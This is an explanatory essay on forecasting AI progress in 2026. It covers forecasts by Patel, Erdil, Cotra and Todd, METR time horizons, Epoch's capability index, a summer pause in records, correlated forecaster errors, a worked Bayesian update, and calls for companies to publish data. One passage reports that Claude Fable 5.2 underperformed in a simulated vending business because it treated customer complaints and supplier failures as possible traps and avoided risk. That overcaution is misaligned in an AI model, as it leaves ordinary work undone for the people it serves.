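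The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of open problems by persistence and by combining ideas from neighbouring fields. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI companies need such questions less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while companies mostly want a recipe for training better models and can test whether it works.

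The analogy is weakest for ideas that help only at large scale. A program can check a proof with little compute, but testing whether a method improves a frontier model may take an expensive training run. Patel doesn't claim that today's models can replace office workers. The follow-up *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats that the models' limited ability to learn on the job makes them less productive.

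Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil accepts that AI helps with research but doubts that the resulting feedback loop can run for many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. He puts the chance that it will do so within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

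The medians make these two seem further apart than they are. Someone who gives an event a 52% chance by the end of 2027 has a median in that year, while someone who gives it a 20% chance by 2029 and thinks it could otherwise take decades may have a median of 2040. A 20% chance of superhuman AI within three years might justify most of the same government preparations as a 50% chance. Patel reports that both men thought so too.

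### Forecasts that were too slow

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then called the month-old forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

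The 12-hour estimate had a very wide interval and would not have justified such a large change alone. Cotra relied more on the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and other agents had built a web browser and a compiler. METR's old suite could not confirm a horizon of 100 hours, so the revised guess is hard to score.

An earlier talk, CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, extended METR's seven-month doubling trend to forecast that models would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a full day in early 2027. Models reached that rate on METR's software tasks about a year sooner.

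Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores many such forecasts, including his own.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
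| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (survey of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

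The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years later, an OpenAI system solved one of these problems in 88 hours. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

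Todd traces his early misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extended low test scores in a straight line. When scores follow an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains don't reliably predict small later ones.

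The overall pace of AI 2027 has held up better than most forecasts. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. In November, they estimated that the speed-up from AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Calling AI 2027 simply right or wrong is a poor summary, because progress can be behind the scenario on some measures and ahead on others.

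### Forecasts that were too early

Older forecasts erred in the opposite direction, predicting advances too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who said in 1965 that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, about four times as long as they predicted.

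Recent forecasts have also set dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven forecasts and had graded five by September 2026. It graded one correct, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the four it graded wrong, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code.

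Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that this would happen within three to six months. Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei later said it had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere. Mowshowitz still judged the forecast clearly wrong. Todd's rule of thumb, that something company leaders predict in six months will take six to eighteen, would have given a better forecast.

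These collections can't show how often the dates in AI forecasts are too early. The Archive lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, and the Ledger includes the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme.

People who expected a plateau have also been wrong recently, first about the "scaling wall" of late 2024 and again after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. According to Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan then declared the idea of imminent human-level AI effectively disproved. The best measured time horizon rose at least sevenfold in the nine months after GPT-5's release. Krishnan may still be right that human-level AI is not imminent, but one disappointing product was poor evidence for that. Some safety researchers also pushed their dates back during 2025 because AI performance was so uneven, and had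 to bring them forward again within a year.

### What does a run of errors justify?

All seven forecasts in the table of results were too slow. They all depended on how fast models improved between 2024 and 2026, so their errors were not independent, and one surprise about that rate could have produced most of the misses. If the errors had been independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of all seven being too slow would have been 1 in 128.

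A forecaster should therefore correct the cause of the error and make no further adjustment for it. For the one-month milestone, replacing a seven-month doubling time with 4.3 months cuts the wait from 24 months to 15. Taking off another 40%, on the grounds that AI forecasts are always too slow, would give nine months but count the same evidence twice.

The direction of the error has also depended on what was being forecast. The recent forecasts that underestimated progress were mainly about test scores, mathematics and revenue. Forecasts that AI would replace radiologists or join the workforce expected these changes too early. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A correction based on mathematics benchmarks should therefore not be applied unchanged to forecasts of harms that depend on physical work or on how institutions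 respond.

Repeated revisions in the same direction are another warning sign, because a forecaster who expects to shorten a date next month should shorten it now. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months before METR's report. The AI Futures Project's record looks better on this test over the full period, because it moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, but all three of its 2026 revisions moved them earlier.

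### Are the forecasters independent?

Agreement is strong evidence only when people could have made different mistakes. Statisticians describe this with the correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A group of n forecasters is then worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

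Nobody has measured ρ for AI forecasters, but there are reasons to think it is high. METR's report was the largest influence on the AI Futures Project in November, and Patel and Christiano cite it too. If METR overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, all of these forecasters' dates are probably too early. The public can't check METR's estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

The forecasters also know and influence one another. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, for help with the essay that announced his change of mind. Scott Alexander, the critic of early plateau forecasts, also helped write AI 2027. Sarma and colleagues say that the shift towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because several independent methods show it, but their review thanks both Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments. It isn't improper to ask the best-informed colleagues for advice in a small field,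 but five similar dates should therefore count for much less than five separate findings. AI forecasting systems don't solve the problem, since they draw on the same reports and essays.

Superforecasters and surveyed researchers are further from this circle and have generally predicted later dates. They have also underestimated recent progress more than people inside it have, so their distance has not made them more accurate. Erdil is a useful check because he knows the same evidence and people but still thinks a runaway loop is unlikely within three years. METR's report can't settle that disagreement, because a doubling of the pace at one company shows that AI is helping with research but not how long the help will keep compounding.

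## What evidence would separate acceleration from a plateau?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how long AI's help with research will keep compounding, and a few more years of data should show which of them is closer to right. The table lists six things forecasters can watch for earlier signs, and what they should see on each of the four paths.

| Observation | Steady exponential | Faster than exponential | One S-curve near its ceiling | Chain of S-curves |
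|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on several unsaturated measures (logarithmic scale or ECI) | Constant | Keeps rising | Falls on all of them | Falls, then jumps with a new method |
| Capability gained per tenfold increase in compute | Roughly constant | Rises | Falls | Falls for the old method, recovers with a new one |
| Tasks that are hard to check automatically | Improve steadily, perhaps from a low level | Improve faster, perhaps after a delay | Stall | May stall until a method suits them |
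| Unreleased models | Constant lead over public ones | Growing lead | Hardly any lead | Large lead when a new method is in testing |
| Share of research done by AI | Rises | Rises, and progress speeds up | Can still rise | Rises |
| Revenue | Grows | Grows | Can grow for years as more people adopt existing models | Grows |

### Which observations discriminate

The slopes of capability trends are the most direct evidence. If language models are near a ceiling, growth should slow at about the same time on every measure that isn't saturated. A slowdown on only one index may be caused by how that index is built. But slopes can't be used to tell a single S-curve from a chain of S-curves until a new method arrives.

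The ECI can keep rising at a steady rate even as each increase in training compute yields a smaller gain. Suppose it rises 14 points in a year while training compute grows fivefold, a rate of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. If compute had to grow tenfold for another 14-point rise the next year, the slope would be unchanged, but the gain per tenfold increase would have fallen by 30%. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the leading closed models, and spending is a poor substitute for compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, but that probably includes the cost of serving customers.

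Unreleased models can show a change months early, and METR relied heavily on them to estimate that Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The shape of that change is less clear. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. This pattern is closer to what a chain of S-curves would produce. Neither version shows a growth rate that keeps rising, which faster-than-exponential growth would require.

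Results on tasks that are hard to check mostly show how general a change in the pace of progress is. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI ran only one round of testing, so the results don't show how fast models are improving at this work.

Comparisons between generations are mixed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 19 percentage points on a programming test. On tasks from 44 occupations, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower, which means the older model's work would win about 56% of pairwise comparisons. Astra took about half as many steps on these tasks, so its lower score may reflect less effort rather than less ability. On multi-week office projects,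 it scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor.

The evidence in the last two rows is consistent with every path. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers could keep finding new uses for agents even if the models had stopped improving. Some of the increase may also come from switching to Astra, which costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. AI's share of research is informative only alongside the pace of progress. If AI does a growing share of the work but progress doesn't speed up, the feedback is weak.

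### How long a change takes to show

Suppose growth on the ECI halved from 14 points a year to 7. The frontier would then fall behind the old trend by 7 points a year, or 3.5 points after six months. Epoch AI's 90% margin for Claude Fable 5 is about 3.2 points either way, so a single new model would be unlikely to reveal the slowdown before then. Even at six months, the chance of detecting it would be close to even, because measurement error is about as likely to hide the gap as to exaggerate it. A fairly reliable verdict would require a gap of about twice the margin, or 6.4 points, which would take about 11 months.

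Larger changes show sooner. If growth stopped or doubled, the gap would widen by 14 points a year and reach 3.5 points in three months.

Testing several models helps because their individual errors partly cancel. If one model's margin is m and the errors of n models have a correlation of ρ, the margin on their average is

margin = m × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

The table shows this margin, and how long a halving of growth takes to open a gap of that size.

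| Models tested | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points, 5.5 months | 3.2 points, 5.5 months |
| 4 | 1.6 points, 2.7 months | 2.5 points, 4.3 months |
| 10 | 1.0 points, 1.7 months | 2.4 points, 4.1 months |
| 100 | 0.3 points, 0.5 months | 2.3 points, 3.9 months |

When scores share errors, going from four models to a hundred saves less than two weeks. ECI scores share errors because Epoch AI calculates them all from the same collection of benchmarks. If a new benchmark is easier than the index assumes, every model tested on it looks better than it is. An error that raised all models' scores equally would not change the slope, but new benchmarks are mostly used on new models, so these errors can change it. A second index built from different tests would therefore help more than adding dozens of models to the first.

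In practice, forecasters have needed longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the previous acceleration to April 2024, using data up to November 2025, 19 months later.

### The missing records of summer 2026

The highest public score on the ECI rose from 161.7 on 23 April 2026 to 162.5 on 9 June. No model had beaten that score by 1 September, although the record would have risen about five points since April if it had followed the trend.

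At the time, the 84-day wait could have been a plateau, but it was shorter than two earlier waits, of 96 and 104 days, that came just after the first reasoning models. Even a complete halt in June would have opened a gap of only 3.2 points by September, the same as one model's margin.

Most developers' own model lines kept improving while the record stood almost still.

| Model line | Spring version | Summer version | Gain in ECI points |
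|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI, standard models | GPT-5.5, 158.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 161.1 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.8, 157.7 | Claude Opus 5, 161.6 | 3.9 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 154.4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | April version, 149.2 | August version, 155.2 | 5.9 |

These gains don't rule out a ceiling, because weaker models could also catch up with a leader that had stalled. OpenAI's models are more informative. Three of the company's previous four records came from expensive "Pro" versions, which scored between 1.8 and 3.0 points above the standard ones, but Epoch AI's table has no Pro version of GPT-5.6. If one had been released alongside GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July with the same advantage, it would have scored between 162.8 and 164.1, a new record close to the trend line's 163.1.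 This estimate is rough, because OpenAI divided GPT-5.6 into three sizes and Sol may not match the old standard version.

Politics also affected release dates. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 until 30 June and then restricted access to GPT-5.6.

Measurement problems made the pause harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test questions or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that evaluators disagreed about how to score this. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Epoch AI's scores also changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives the first figures as 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, but by September they were 161.6 and 162.5. Both revisions were larger than the 0.8-point rise in the record.

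Later models settled the matter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe that score as above the trend that held before Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, lists Fable 5.2 at 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. Both scores were above the 167.9 that the old trend predicted for that date. The record rose almost 12 points from April to November, while the trend predicted a rise of under 8.

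Release timing therefore explains most of the pause, and measurement error probably explains some of it. The size of the rebound is less certain because Epoch AI has adopted a new statistical method for the index, so the September and November scores may not be strictly comparable. Barry (2026) describes the new method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

### Common false signals

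Scores on a saturated test can level off even while AI capabilities are accelerating. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Lee points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores can't go much above 93%. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Replacing saturated tests creates a different problem, because scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's index in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. The index had become harder in between, and Fable 5's own score had dropped to 60 by late July, so the two nearly equal scores don't mean that Anthropic made no progress in those five months. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed another saturated test and put GPT-6 Astra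 four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, with a different set of tests, the lead was six points.

Looking only at models that set records introduces a bias, because a record goes to a model that is both good and lucky. A 90% margin of 3.2 points corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. If five equally capable models come out, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, and with ten models, about 3 points. A busier release schedule can therefore raise the record even if models haven't improved. An unusually lucky record can also make the months after it look like a plateau.

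Epoch AI checked for this problem in its April study of acceleration. It repeated the analysis with all the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It then repeated it with daily values interpolated between records, so that frequent releases did not count as faster progress. Its main conclusions held both times.

Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are. Private test sets help guard against this, and in September Artificial Analysis doubled their weight in its index to 40%. Tests can also understate a model's ability. Fable 5.2 did badly at running a simulated vending-machine business, partly because it avoided financial risk and treated customer complaints and supplier failures as possible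 traps. Its low score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real business.

Finally, a higher score may just reflect more spending per answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on Artificial Analysis's index at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, a much larger difference than its lead over its predecessor. When Fable 5 came out, it scored 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8 but cost twice as much to run on the index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Comparing models at equal cost avoids this problem. Astra was a real advance once cost is taken into account, since in September it matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

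### Revenue as an indicator

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers have little reason to pay for a model that only does well on tests, and developers use the revenue to buy compute for the next model.

His total for the frontier companies was growing 8-fold a year by early 2026, up from 3.2-fold in 2024, but much of that increase came from Anthropic's rising share. A total's growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows about 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

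| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

A forecaster should therefore look at each company separately. Anthropic's own growth did speed up, to an annual rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, but Todd thought this was unlikely to last because there wasn't enough compute to serve that many customers.

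Revenue growth also has to slow soon, whether AI progress accelerates or plateaus. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annualised $100 billion by July 2026. Three more years of 8-fold annual growth would take that to $51 trillion, nearly half of the world's current economic output. Slower revenue growth would therefore be poor evidence of a plateau in capability. Steady growth is also poor evidence against a plateau, because customers can take years to adopt what existing models can do. Revenue is more useful for judging whether developers can afford to keep scaling.

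Todd also suggested watching the price of compute, which should rise if the value of AI workers grows faster than the supply of chips. The rental price of AI chips had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months before he wrote. A shortage of chips or memory would also raise the price.

His other indicators gave mixed results. He estimated that Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, double what the trend implied, but METR's figure was about four hours. He also asked whether the next one or two big releases would beat the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it and Fable 5 was 0.5 above, both well within the margin of error.

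### A worked Bayesian update

Bayes' rule gives how much such evidence should change a forecast. A forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then divides each product by their sum. The example below has four possible growth rates on the ECI after June 2026 and two pieces of evidence: no new record by 1 September, and a score of at least 173.4 in November.

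| Growth after June | Prior | Chance of no record | Probability in September | Chance of 173.4 or more | Probability in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 28 points a year | 10% | 10% | 3% | 50% | 34% |
| Stays at 14 | 65% | 20% | 45% | 7% | 62% |
| Halves to 7 | 15% | 40% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Stops | 10% | 90% | 31% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

For a complete stop, the first product is 10% × 90%, or 0.09. The four products add up to 0.29, and 0.09 / 0.29 is 31%.

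The priors are invented, and so are most of the chances in the third column. The 20% is based on the twelve earlier waits between records, two of which were longer than 84 days. The 7% comes from Epoch AI's prediction interval for the next record-setter. In early November the upper end of that interval was about 173.9, which the next record should exceed only 5% of the time. The other chances in the column with the 7% come from shifting the centre of the interval to match each growth rate.

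In September, a forecaster with these priors should have tripled the probability of a stop but still thought it less likely than unchanged growth. In November, they should have almost ruled out a stop and raised the probability of a doubling to one in three, although a single high score could also have come from the old trend and some luck.

The 0.6% estimate is too confident because it depends on the November score being on the same scale as the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new method, or some other shared error, would have produced a score that high whatever the true growth rate. The final probability of a stop then rises to 16%, and the probability of a doubling falls to 18%. A forecaster can reduce this doubt by checking other measures, such as Artificial Analysis's index, which uses a different scoring method and also showed clear gains that autumn.

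### What companies know and outsiders do not

Developers can fill in the most informative rows of the table of observations long before anyone else. They know how unreleased models score, how much compute each one took and how much of the gain came from better algorithms. They also have records of what their agents do at work. Outsiders mostly see finished products, when the companies choose to release them.

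If a developer finishes its models three months before release, publishing their scores immediately would let outsiders notice a slowdown three months sooner. Testing four models with independent errors instead of one would save outsiders about as much time.

If companies published their training compute, outsiders could calculate how many ECI points each tenfold increase in compute adds, and even rough figures would help. Suppose companies rounded compute to the nearest factor of two, so each figure could be off by up to a factor of 1.4. If compute grew fivefold and scores rose 14 ECI points each year, the estimate after one year could fall anywhere from 14 to 35 points per tenfold increase, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. After three years, the range would narrow to between 18 and 23. Rough figures might also partly address Anthropic's objection that detailed ones could help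 competitors go faster.

AI companies are starting to release some of this information. OpenAI has published success rates for its internal agents, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that it has also released perplexity figures for its base models and agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but METR had to leave most of its strongest evidence out of the public report.

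OpenAI argues that AI companies should be required to track and publish indicators of how much AI is accelerating its own development. Voluntary reports are harder to interpret, because a company can stop publishing an indicator when it becomes inconvenient. It might do this to reassure investors if its progress was slowing, or to avoid regulation if its progress was speeding up.
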